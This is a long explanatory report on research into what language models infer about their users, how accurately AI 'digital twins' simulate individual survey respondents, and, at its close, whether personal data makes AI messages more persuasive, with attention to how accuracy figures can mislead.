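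Probes on Llama and Gemma usually beat guessing, but not by much. Their accuracy was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false labels and missed cases. On tests with two equally common groups, the best probes scored around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing. With all the groups included in their natural proportions, the best scored around 40.

They also asked Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model, to infer seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always choosing the most common answer on only two of them, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, far below that baseline's 59.7. The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning to save computing costs, so the test may understate what it can infer. People also reveal more over months of use than in one conversation.

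The models' answers still varied with the conversation. The researchers ended each conversation with the same questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was only about $360. The models tended to recommend higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job hunting.

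In PRISM, Gemma's salary recommendations for two people from the same group who had discussed the same broad topic differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference was $1,508 if the people came from different groups, and $1,678 if they came from the same group but had discussed different topics. Topic thus mattered far more than group, though most of the variation remained even between people who shared both. In the other dataset, where most conversations began with one of 560 set prompts, topic was a much stronger predictor.

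A model could therefore recommend a lower salary to Doreen because she had just asked for the cheapest flight to Boston, without representing her as a woman, as 58 or as poor. This can still disadvantage whole groups. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations.

### Testing the model's estimate instead of the facts

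Probes that do poorly against the facts about users may still be reading the model correctly, because the model's own estimate may be wrong. If a model wrongly took Doreen for someone with little money, a probe that reported this accurately would be scored as wrong. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce therefore compare their readings with what they call a revealed belief. They add a follow-up request, such as asking where to renew a driving licence, that forces the model to assume something about the user. Another model then identifies the assumption in the reply.

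Instead of a linear probe, some researchers used a decoder, a copy of the language model with extra training that receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. To train it, they put a fact about the user in the model's instructions, such as that the user exercises a few times a month, and then had the user ask how many calories to eat. The decoder received activations only from the question, which did not state the fact. It also worked on attributes left out of its training, so it was doing more than matching words in the question to labels. But the instructions had usually stated or strongly hinted at the fact, so the language model's task was easier than inferring it from how someone writes.

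They also tested the decoder by changing the network. They found small sets of neurons, the network's computing units, that influence which country a model assigns to a user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the French set made the model more likely to give the user's country as France, and the decoder's reading shifted the same way, even though the text was unchanged. A decoder given activations from only one middle layer read attributes about as well as one given activations from every layer, but it was much worse at steering the model.

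The results on real conversations are more modest. Choi and colleagues followed PRISM conversations with requests for an obituary and a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life, and counted only those in which Llama 3.1 8B assumed the same gender in both answers. In these conversations, the decoder matched the gender users reported 61% of the time and the gender the model assumed 73% of the time. It also predicted the assumed gender better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. The researchers could not find suitable follow-up requests for any other attribute, or for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, because the requests themselves biased the answers. Variants of "Write a story about me" almost always produced a story about a woman.

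For the larger model, the researchers could compare the decoder's output only with users' reported gender, and it was right 47% of the time. Always guessing the most common gender in PRISM scored slightly higher in the 2026 study of topics. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same lab, trains similar decoders to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and these can also recover user attributes.

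### What a researcher could read about Doreen

Probes would be most reliable for attributes Doreen had stated outright. In the 2025 experiments, probes on Llama still identified these more than 90% of the time after six more rounds of neutral conversation, though on OLMo the figure for age fell to 67%. If she had mentioned only the school kitchen and her brother, a researcher might recover the model's guess about her gender more often than not. There is little evidence that anyone could reliably recover its guess about her education or income from one such conversation.

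Asking the assistant what it has inferred about a user is no substitute for reading its activations. When Choi and colleagues asked the 70B model about users' gender in PRISM, it answered correctly 26% of the time in its own words and 6% when given options, worse than the smaller model both times. All these experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. For ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, normally only the provider can read the activations, so outsiders have to compare the answers that different users receive.

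## How accurately can an AI simulate a specific person?

A digital twin is easier to check than a model's unwritten estimate of its user, because researchers can compare the twin's answers with the person's own.

### How to build a twin and test it

Suppose university researchers build an AI twin of Doreen from a long interview and a survey. They hold out some of her survey answers and give a language model the interview, the remaining answers, or both. They then ask the model the questions whose answers they held out. Comparing its answers with Doreen's shows whether the twin can predict her answers or only repeat them.

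Two weeks later, the researchers ask Doreen the same questions again. She will probably change some of her answers, perhaps because she misread a question or never had a firm view. The share that stays the same is her test-retest agreement. A twin performs well if it matches her first answers as often as her second answers do.

For questions with distinct options, such as a person's religion, researchers usually count exact matches. For answers on a numerical scale, they often measure how close the twin came:

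accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

One way to score accuracy is to subtract the difference between two answers, divided by the scale's range, from 1. If Doreen answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Under exact matching, it would score 0. In the studies below, random answers score around 0.6 under this formula and 35% under exact matching, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

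### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues ran the best-known test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first version November 2024). The figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which includes new twins built on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script of 99 questions, beginning with a request for the participant's life story, and added about 80 follow-up questions. The script came from another research project, so the researchers could not tailor the interview to the test. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and most of the scoring uses these answers. The researchers checked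 every survey question against every interview question and dropped the 27 that overlapped, which left 150 survey questions.

| What the prediction used | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| The participant's short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
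| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Given only demographic details such as age, race and political orientation, the model did little better than a program that gives everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points. Out of 150 questions, the average twin got about 91 right from demographics and 109 from the interview and survey together, while the average participant repeated 119 of their own answers.

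The highest score came from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. Fine-tuning it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. When the team fine-tuned it with demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%, so the training helped little without detailed personal data. This method also requires other people's answers to the question, which a company testing a new product doesn't have. An ordinary statistical model built from decision trees, which also learned from other people's answers, scored 72.6%, about the same as the combined twins scored without those answers.

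The interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. Even after the team removed overlapping questions, participants answered about one in ten survey questions during their interviews, usually while discussing something else. For another four in ten, the interview gave the model some basis for inferring the answer. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

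Much less than two hours of talk was enough for most of the benefit. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%, so the participants' manner of speaking contributed little.

### What normalised accuracy hides

The last column of the table gives normalised accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest agreement. For the combined twins, this is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92%. This allows for inconsistency in people's own answers, but it also makes a twin built from very little information look impressive. A twin given only demographics scores 76% (60.4 ÷ 79.5), and predicting the most common answers scores 75% without using any information about the individual.

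The demographic score is a more informative baseline. The participants' own agreement was 19.1 points above it, and the combined twins scored 12.4 points above it, or 65% of that difference.

The 2024 version became known for reporting that its interview-based twins, which used an older model, predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, and it could easily be mistaken for the share of answers the twins got right. In the revised version, the interview-based twins get 69% of answers right, which becomes 87% after the same division. *Conditional Endorsement*, a simulation of how adults with different skills would judge Canada's AI strategy, still quoted the 85% figure in November 2026.

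A person's test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark for a twin's accuracy, but a twin could in principle exceed it and so score above 100%. Suppose Doreen would say yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a twin that always said yes would match her 90% of the time.

### Personality and money

Personal data also improved predictions of the Big Five personality traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with the interview and survey. Participants differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30. The demographic twins were no more accurate than predicting the sample average for every participant.

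The two-hour interview and the survey did not, however, help the model predict what a particular person would do with real money. Participants played five games from behavioural economics, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away, and could earn up to $10 extra. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Fine-tuning reduced the model's error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same choice for almost everyone.

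Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. If they are right, a longer interview wouldn't make a simulation much more accurate, though a record of past behaviour might.

Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but the revision came afterwards.

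### Twin-2K-500

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 American adults to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning, finances and economic preferences. Participants spent almost two and a half hours answering over four rounds, the last of which repeated some earlier questions.

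The researchers held out participants' answers to 16 classic experiments on judgement and a task about buying products at different prices. Scored by how close they came to these answers, twins built on GPT-4.1-mini reached 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for the participants themselves when retested. Dividing by the retest score gives a normalised accuracy of about 88% for the twins and 72% for random answers. The researchers didn't compare these twins with twins given only demographics, so the result doesn't show what the participants' other answers added.

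The twins reproduced the human result in half of the 16 experiments. In one that they failed, participants chose whether to accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. Another experiment tested whether seeing a high or low number first pulls people's guesses towards it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, regardless of the number shown or what the prompt said about the person.

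The journal version, *Database Report* (2025), says the twins' results may be a lower bound, because researchers are still looking for better ways to build twins.

### New questions for the same people

Classic experiments are also a doubtful test because a language model has probably read about them and may reproduce the published result without simulating anyone. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people from the Twin-2K-500 panel mostly new questions. The study, since published in *Science Advances*, combines 19 smaller studies, all registered before they began. Together they cover 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The main twins used GPT-4.1 and were given all the person's answers from the earlier dataset.

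| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers in Twin-2K-500 | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no information about the person, and the difference between the full twins and the demographic twins could easily be due to chance. The same panel's retest score was 0.817, but it came from the older questions, so it is only a rough guide here. Dividing the full twins' accuracy by this score gives a normalised accuracy of about 92%, the same as Park and colleagues' combined twins, but a model with no information about the person would score 90% by the same calculation.

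The twins do better on correlation, though the correlations are still low. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic twin might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. Twins may therefore help predict which of two people is more likely to support a policy, even if they poorly predict what either person would say about it.

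The twins were also a poor substitute for a small survey. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Peng and colleagues calculated that surveying roughly ten people would estimate the average about as well.

Some of the difficulty comes from the data rather than the language model. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. A person's 500-plus answers to standard questionnaires apparently contain only limited information about how they will respond to an unfamiliar question. The twins did reasonably well by this comparison, since they had no answers to the new questions to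 learn from.

Changing the language model did not help much. The team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, so the choice of model could explain part of the difference from Park and colleagues' results.

### Why the two teams' correlations can't be compared

Park and colleagues reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each twin's answers with the person's across many questions, one participant at a time. Peng and colleagues compared the twins' answers with the people's across all participants, one question at a time.

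Correlations calculated across questions and across people can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose people's average answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6. Doreen answers 1, 4 and 7, and her neighbour answers 3, 4 and 5. A program with no information about either woman predicts the average answers for both. Across questions, its correlation with each woman is 1, because its answers and hers both rise in equal steps. Across people, the correlation is undefined, because the program gives both women the same answer to each question. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

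A model can therefore raise its correlation across questions by predicting the item means, the average answer to each question. This probably explains why the demographic twins in Park and colleagues' personality results had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants, even though their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample average for everyone.

For survey questions with ordered answers, the revised paper also estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers. This was 0.64 for the combined twins and 0.76 for the participants' retest. The result suggests that the twins captured real differences between people, but 0.64 isn't directly comparable with 0.20 either, because such estimates are usually higher than ordinary correlations and the questions were different.

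The choice of test questions may matter most. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which the interviews covered at length, and the survey-based twins also received answers to other questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about hiring algorithms, online privacy and luxury goods. They also objected that nobody could tell how much the interview questions overlapped with the test, because the interviews are not public. The revised paper explains how the team removed overlapping questions, which answers much of that objection, but other researchers still can't check the transcripts for answers to test questions that came up in passing.

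A smaller experiment also suggests that people's answers in new situations are harder to predict. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese report on research from MIT and elsewhere, describes interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model inferred their current views with 77.6% accuracy but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6% accuracy. The participants' own consistency was 85.7%. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but more rounds did not reliably raise it further. On healthcare, GPT-4o usually predicted the direction correctly when a person's view changed, but it was right only 49% of the time about whether the view would change.

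### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways their digital twins differed from people. Park and colleagues tested for most of these differences in the revised version of their paper, and their results help show which ones better data can reduce.

The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the full twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. This is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about someone will make smaller errors on average by guessing near the middle. But a simulated survey with too little variation will miss people with extreme views. Park and colleagues found that answers from demographic twins varied 70% as much as people's, and answers from combined twins 87% as much. Their combined twins also agreed with the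 actual person more often than with a generic simulation (73% against 64%), while their demographic twins agreed more often with the generic simulation.

The full twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of twins given only demographics than to those of the real people, although both kinds of twin used the same language model and demographic details, which weakens this evidence. Park and colleagues' combined twins agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction. Twins built from people's short descriptions of themselves agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found a similar fault in models that simulate whole samples rather than named individuals, which tend to exaggerate the differences between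 demographic groups.

Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups of people than for others.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins expressed more trust in others, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising than the people they represented. A company that used twins to find out whether customers minded being profiled would therefore tend to underestimate their objections. Park and colleagues found almost no slant towards liberal or conservative answers, but they did not test attitudes to technology in this way.

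Finally, the twins were more rational and knowledgeable than the people they simulated. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and avoided some common errors of judgement. In one new experiment, they did not show people's usual tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, but they showed it strongly in a famous experiment on the same tendency, most likely because the model had read about that experiment. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and this was the only one that did not shrink when they added interviews and surveys.

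They also measured the size of experimental effects. Twins given only demographics exaggerated the difference between the treated and untreated groups by a median factor of 8.2 in five experiments. The interview and survey reduced this to 4.9. A researcher who used either kind of twin to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people.

### Who and what twins simulate worst

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. They were also less accurate for people with strong liberal or conservative views and for those whose religious attendance was low or high.

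The twins' correlations with people were lower for politics, for judgements of whether something is good or bad, and for questions where one answer makes a better impression than another. On those last questions, the twins tended to give the more respectable answer. Correlations were higher for reasoning, attitudes to technology, personality and conflict between people. Doreen's twin might therefore predict how she would handle an argument in the kitchen better than whether she would admit to smoking again.

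A model may score lower for one group because its members are less consistent in their own answers, rather than because the model simulates them less well. Park and colleagues checked this by comparing the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups with the same gap in how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested.

| Groups compared by | Demographic twins | Combined twins | People's own retest |
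|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

With the interview and survey added, none of these gaps was larger than the gap in people's own consistency. The gap between men and women was below one point for every kind of twin. Detailed personal data did not narrow every gap, though. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and twins built from interviews alone had a wider gap by race than demographic twins.

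The result for education is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about people who did not finish high school. They made up only 2.3% of the participants, or about 24 people, although the team had aimed for 10.6% to match the American population.

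## How much of a simulation's accuracy is about the person rather than people in general?

Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they enjoy travelling, and the average answer is 60. Doreen answers 80 and her neighbour answers 40. A program that predicts 60 for both is off by 20 points each time, so it scores 80% accuracy without using any information about either woman. A program that predicts 100 for Doreen and 20 for her neighbour is also off by 20 points each time and gets the same score, but its predictions correctly show that Doreen enjoys travelling more than average and her neighbour enjoys it less.

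A question's item mean is the average answer people give to it. A language model can often estimate this from general knowledge, so a digital twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to the person it simulates. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measures how much accuracy remains after removing the part that comes from the item mean.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

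Their method splits each answer in three steps:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = person-specific signal + noise

person-specific signal = general tendency + question-specific preference

Doreen's answer of 80 is 20 points above the item mean of 60. If she would average 76 when asked many times, 16 of those points are person-specific signal and the other 4 are noise, perhaps because she had just booked a holiday. Some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything. If Doreen's ratings are usually 3 points above average, then 3 of the 16 points come from this tendency and the other 13 are specific to travelling. Her answer is therefore 60 + 3 + 13 + 4.

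Researchers can separate signal from noise only if the same people answer the same questions twice. The participants in Twin-2K-500 did this, typically about four weeks apart. On 49 of the repeated questions, Ahn and colleagues found that person-specific signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations (their average squared size) and noise made up the other 38.8%. No model can predict the noise, so no model could explain more than 61.2% of the variance.

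Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 came from question-specific preferences and 6.4 from general tendencies. People differ from the average mainly in how they answer particular questions, so their answers are hard to predict from a general description.

### Four datasets

Ahn and colleagues then took predictions released by other research teams, or generated their own with a released model, and scored them. They subtracted the item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. This gives the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain. For comparison, an item-mean baseline predicted each answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question.

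| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The election result also comes from just four questions.

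The baseline beat the models in all four datasets, so an accuracy of 73% to 77% on these tests is no evidence that a model captures anything specific to the individual. The models could still be useful for new questions, because the baseline relied on other people's answers to each question, which the models mostly did not have.

The predictions in the first dataset were slightly specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other participants, the explained share fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% in 10,000 attempts. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about a third of the signal in people's general tendencies, but only a tenth of the signal in their question-specific preferences. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, falling short of 100% because those answers also contained noise.

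### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Many common measures give a high score to a program that predicts the item mean for everyone.

| Measure | Can item means alone score well? | What it tells a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by distance or exact match | Yes | How far off the predictions are |
| Accuracy divided by people's retest score | Yes | The same, allowing for people's inconsistency |
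| Correlation across questions, for each person | Yes | Whether the model knows which questions get higher answers |
| Correlation across people, for each question | No | Whether the model can tell people apart |
| Share of variance in deviations explained | No | The same, over all questions together |

Dividing a simulation's accuracy by the participants' retest accuracy does not show how much of that accuracy is specific to the person. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 test, the digital twins reached 89.0% of the participants' retest accuracy, while a baseline that predicted each item's mean answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

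Correlation across people has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how far off the predictions are. The program that predicted 100 for Doreen and 20 for her neighbour would have a perfect correlation despite missing both answers by 20 points. A convincing test of a twin therefore needs both a correlation across people and an accuracy score compared with the item-mean baseline.

Few studies report an item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each question for every participant. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 experimental papers that favour using language models in place of human participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline. One of them was the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues. Its 2026 revision adds a similar baseline that uses the most common answer to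 each question.

The right measure also depends on the purpose. A polling company estimating average support for a policy needs accurate average answers to each question, but it does not need the model to distinguish one respondent from another.

### Why richer profiles and newer models helped little

In Peng and colleagues' studies, predictions made without personal information explained 0.1% of the variance in individuals' deviations from the average. Adding demographic details raised this to 2.2%, and adding hundreds of survey answers raised it to 4.4%, which still left most of the variance unexplained.

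One likely reason is that a profile helps only with questions related to its contents. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered less than 1%, although people's preferences were nearly as stable on those questions.

The model may also fail to use information that the profile contains. Ahn and colleagues gave the same survey records to a conventional regression, which also learned from other participants' answers to each question. In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the language model, though some of that advantage came from the other participants' answers. Of the variance in deviations, 61.2% was stable, and even the regression explained only a quarter of that, so the profiles may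 lack much of the information needed to predict the deviations.

A short profile may barely help predict how one person's answers differ from other people's. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested how well models could predict 100 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work from eleven facts about each person, such as age, education and position. A regression on these facts predicted the answers only 1.0% better than the frequencies of other employees' answers did. The study also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. All 14 predicted worse than those frequencies, by 6% to 55%.

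A newer model cannot supply facts that the profile lacks. On Peng and colleagues' questions, GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-5 and the other alternatives by this measure too. Those models explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of the variance in deviations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten families of text-generating models, scoring how closely each model's simulated sample resembled the human one. The newest release did clearly worse than an earlier one in five families and clearly better in none.

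### When fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning made the simulated population look more realistic but made the individual predictions worse. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of human answers. But the question-specific preferences it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in Twin-2K-500.

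These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model was their most accurate. The difference probably lies in the training data. Their model was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on, so it could learn which interview details tend to go with which answer. Fine-tuning helped little when the model had only demographics, so the model learned more than the usual answers. Peng and colleagues tested their model on questions that were not in its training data.

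In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 studies used for its training, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second. The drop in Twin-2K-500 is harder to interpret because few details of that model's fine-tuning have been published.

Even without fine-tuning, Park and colleagues' best twins beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, so they used personal information. The twins' profiles covered many of the same subjects as the test, which fits the finding that profiles help most with related questions.

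### Better results from a German panel

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. It tested twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. Each twin received up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted 183 others. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation of 0.502. The best correlation, 0.590, came from a different model.

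Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated the correlation across people for each question with ordered or numerical answers, then averaged the correlations over questions. Their result accounts for about 35% of the variation between people, compared with 4% for Peng and colleagues' 0.197, which is the same type of correlation. They averaged using a Fisher z transform, which gives extra weight to very high correlations. For example, correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 would average 0.68 instead of 0.55. This may inflate the result somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

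The choice of questions probably explains more of it. The researchers removed near-duplicates but drew the test questions at random from the same pool as the profile questions, so a profile often contained answers on closely related matters. About two-thirds of the test questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Occupation, working hours and education reveal a lot about someone's income but much less about whether they would share a news article, which is the kind of thing Peng and colleagues asked.

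The accuracy figure is harder to judge because the study has no item-mean baseline. Qwen 3, the model with the best correlation, scored 65% to 66% with no personal information and 76.2% with the full profile in the same set-up. This gain of nearly 11 points is far larger than the 1.4 points in Peng and colleagues' studies. But a model can misjudge the typical answer, so the true item means would probably have scored higher than 66%.

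Going from basic demographics to the full profile raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions that were hardest for the model without personal information, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest questions, where the typical answer was usually right anyway.

### Harder questions for a Dutch panel

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using LISS, a long-running panel of Dutch households. They built profiles from answers people gave before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers. In one of their two tests, the questions came from the panel's regular surveys on subjects such as health, work and politics, while the profiles drew on one-off surveys and so did not include the person's previous answers to those questions.

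Without personal information, GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right answer 47.8% of the time. Background details such as age and household raised this to 50.7%, and a written summary of the person's earlier answers raised it to 52.1%. Adding the earlier answers most relevant to each question brought accuracy to about 53%. The best result among the three models tested was 53.6%.

The twins were much better at reproducing how answers were distributed across the whole sample than at predicting individuals' answers. They predicted individuals best when most people answered a question similarly, and when the person tended to answer as others did. A guess based on people in general also works well in these conditions.

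### Knowing how traits go together

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) reports another encouraging result. Language models were given 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-question Big Five personality test. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience.

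The headline result, an R² above 0.88, measures how closely the correlations between traits in the simulated answers matched those among the real participants, such as whether anxious people were also less resilient. Assigning each complete set of simulated answers to the wrong participant would not change the correlations among those answers, so the result does not measure how well the models predicted individuals. It is good evidence that the models can reproduce how traits go together in people in general.

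Liu and colleagues chose this measure because predictions for individuals depend on how closely the Big Five are actually related to the other traits. If the relation is weak, even an ideal model will do poorly. They also report that the models with the strongest correlations between traits predicted individuals best.

However, all the models exaggerated these correlations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's were about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones. The researchers suggest that the models leave out the noise in human answers, which normally weakens correlations. Correlations were indeed stronger among the 309 participants who had not rushed through the questions, but only 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample, so careless answering explains only a small part of the exaggeration.

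The models' written reasoning also fits the split between general tendencies and question-specific preferences. They relied on the right broad traits, such as neuroticism when predicting anxiety, but were poor at identifying which individual answers within a trait mattered most.

### Guessing what one user wants

An assistant that books Doreen's flights has to predict what she wants on a specific question, such as whether to fly direct. If nine in ten passengers prefer a direct flight, an assistant that always books one will please 90% of its users, and its average score will look good. But it will fail the same tenth of users every time, those with unusual wishes.

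If the survey results carry over, a longer description of Doreen would not help much, because her age, job and personality are weak predictors of whether she minds flying overnight. Her remark in June that she can't sleep sitting up is much more useful, because it is close to an earlier answer to the same question. An assistant still shouldn't treat it as a permanent instruction, since people's own earlier answers recovered only 58% of their question-specific preferences. It could reasonably use the remark to rank flights, but it should mention the cheaper overnight one. Where people's wishes vary widely and her profile contains nothing relevant, it would do better to ask her.

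Accuracy also depends on the form of the profile. In the German study, Kinzinger and Hartmann compared profiles containing the original questions and answers with prose summaries of them. One woman had said that a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away did "not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she does not react annoyed, which leaves out how strong her answer was. Using the original answers raised average accuracy by 6 to 7 points for two of the three models and by less than 1 point for the other. Assistants that compile chats into a prose profile may similarly lose the difference between a mild preference and a firm refusal.

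Survey answers also differ from behaviour. Doreen may sincerely say that she avoids overnight flights and then take one to save £90. Even a two-hour interview did not help Park and colleagues' twins predict choices about real money. An assistant that has handled Doreen's bookings for a year has seen her choose between price and comfort several times, which is closer to the decision it needs to predict. None of these studies tested a model on months of such behaviour, so it is not known how much better the assistant's guesses would be.

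## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

An AI can persuade someone without having any information about them. Suppose a clinic wants smokers to join a stop-smoking course. With no message, 5 in every 100 smokers join. If a language model writes to them without any personal information, 13 join, and if it has their profiles, 14 join. The personalised messages lead 9 more people in every 100 to join than no message would, but the profiles account for only one of them.

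To measure how much personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness, researchers have to give the same AI the same task with and without it, but experiments often make a different comparison.

| Personalised AI message compared with | What the difference includes |
|---|---|
| No message | Everything the message does |
| A human persuader | The AI's general skill and the profile |
| A message written for someone else | The gain from a message that fits and the loss from one that doesn't |
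| The same AI's message without the profile | The profile alone |

### Advertisements for a personality type

In a series of experiments published in 2024, early versions of ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people. The model wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they found more effective and filled in a personality questionnaire. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the first advertisement. The experiments also covered trainers, exercise and climate policy. Of 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

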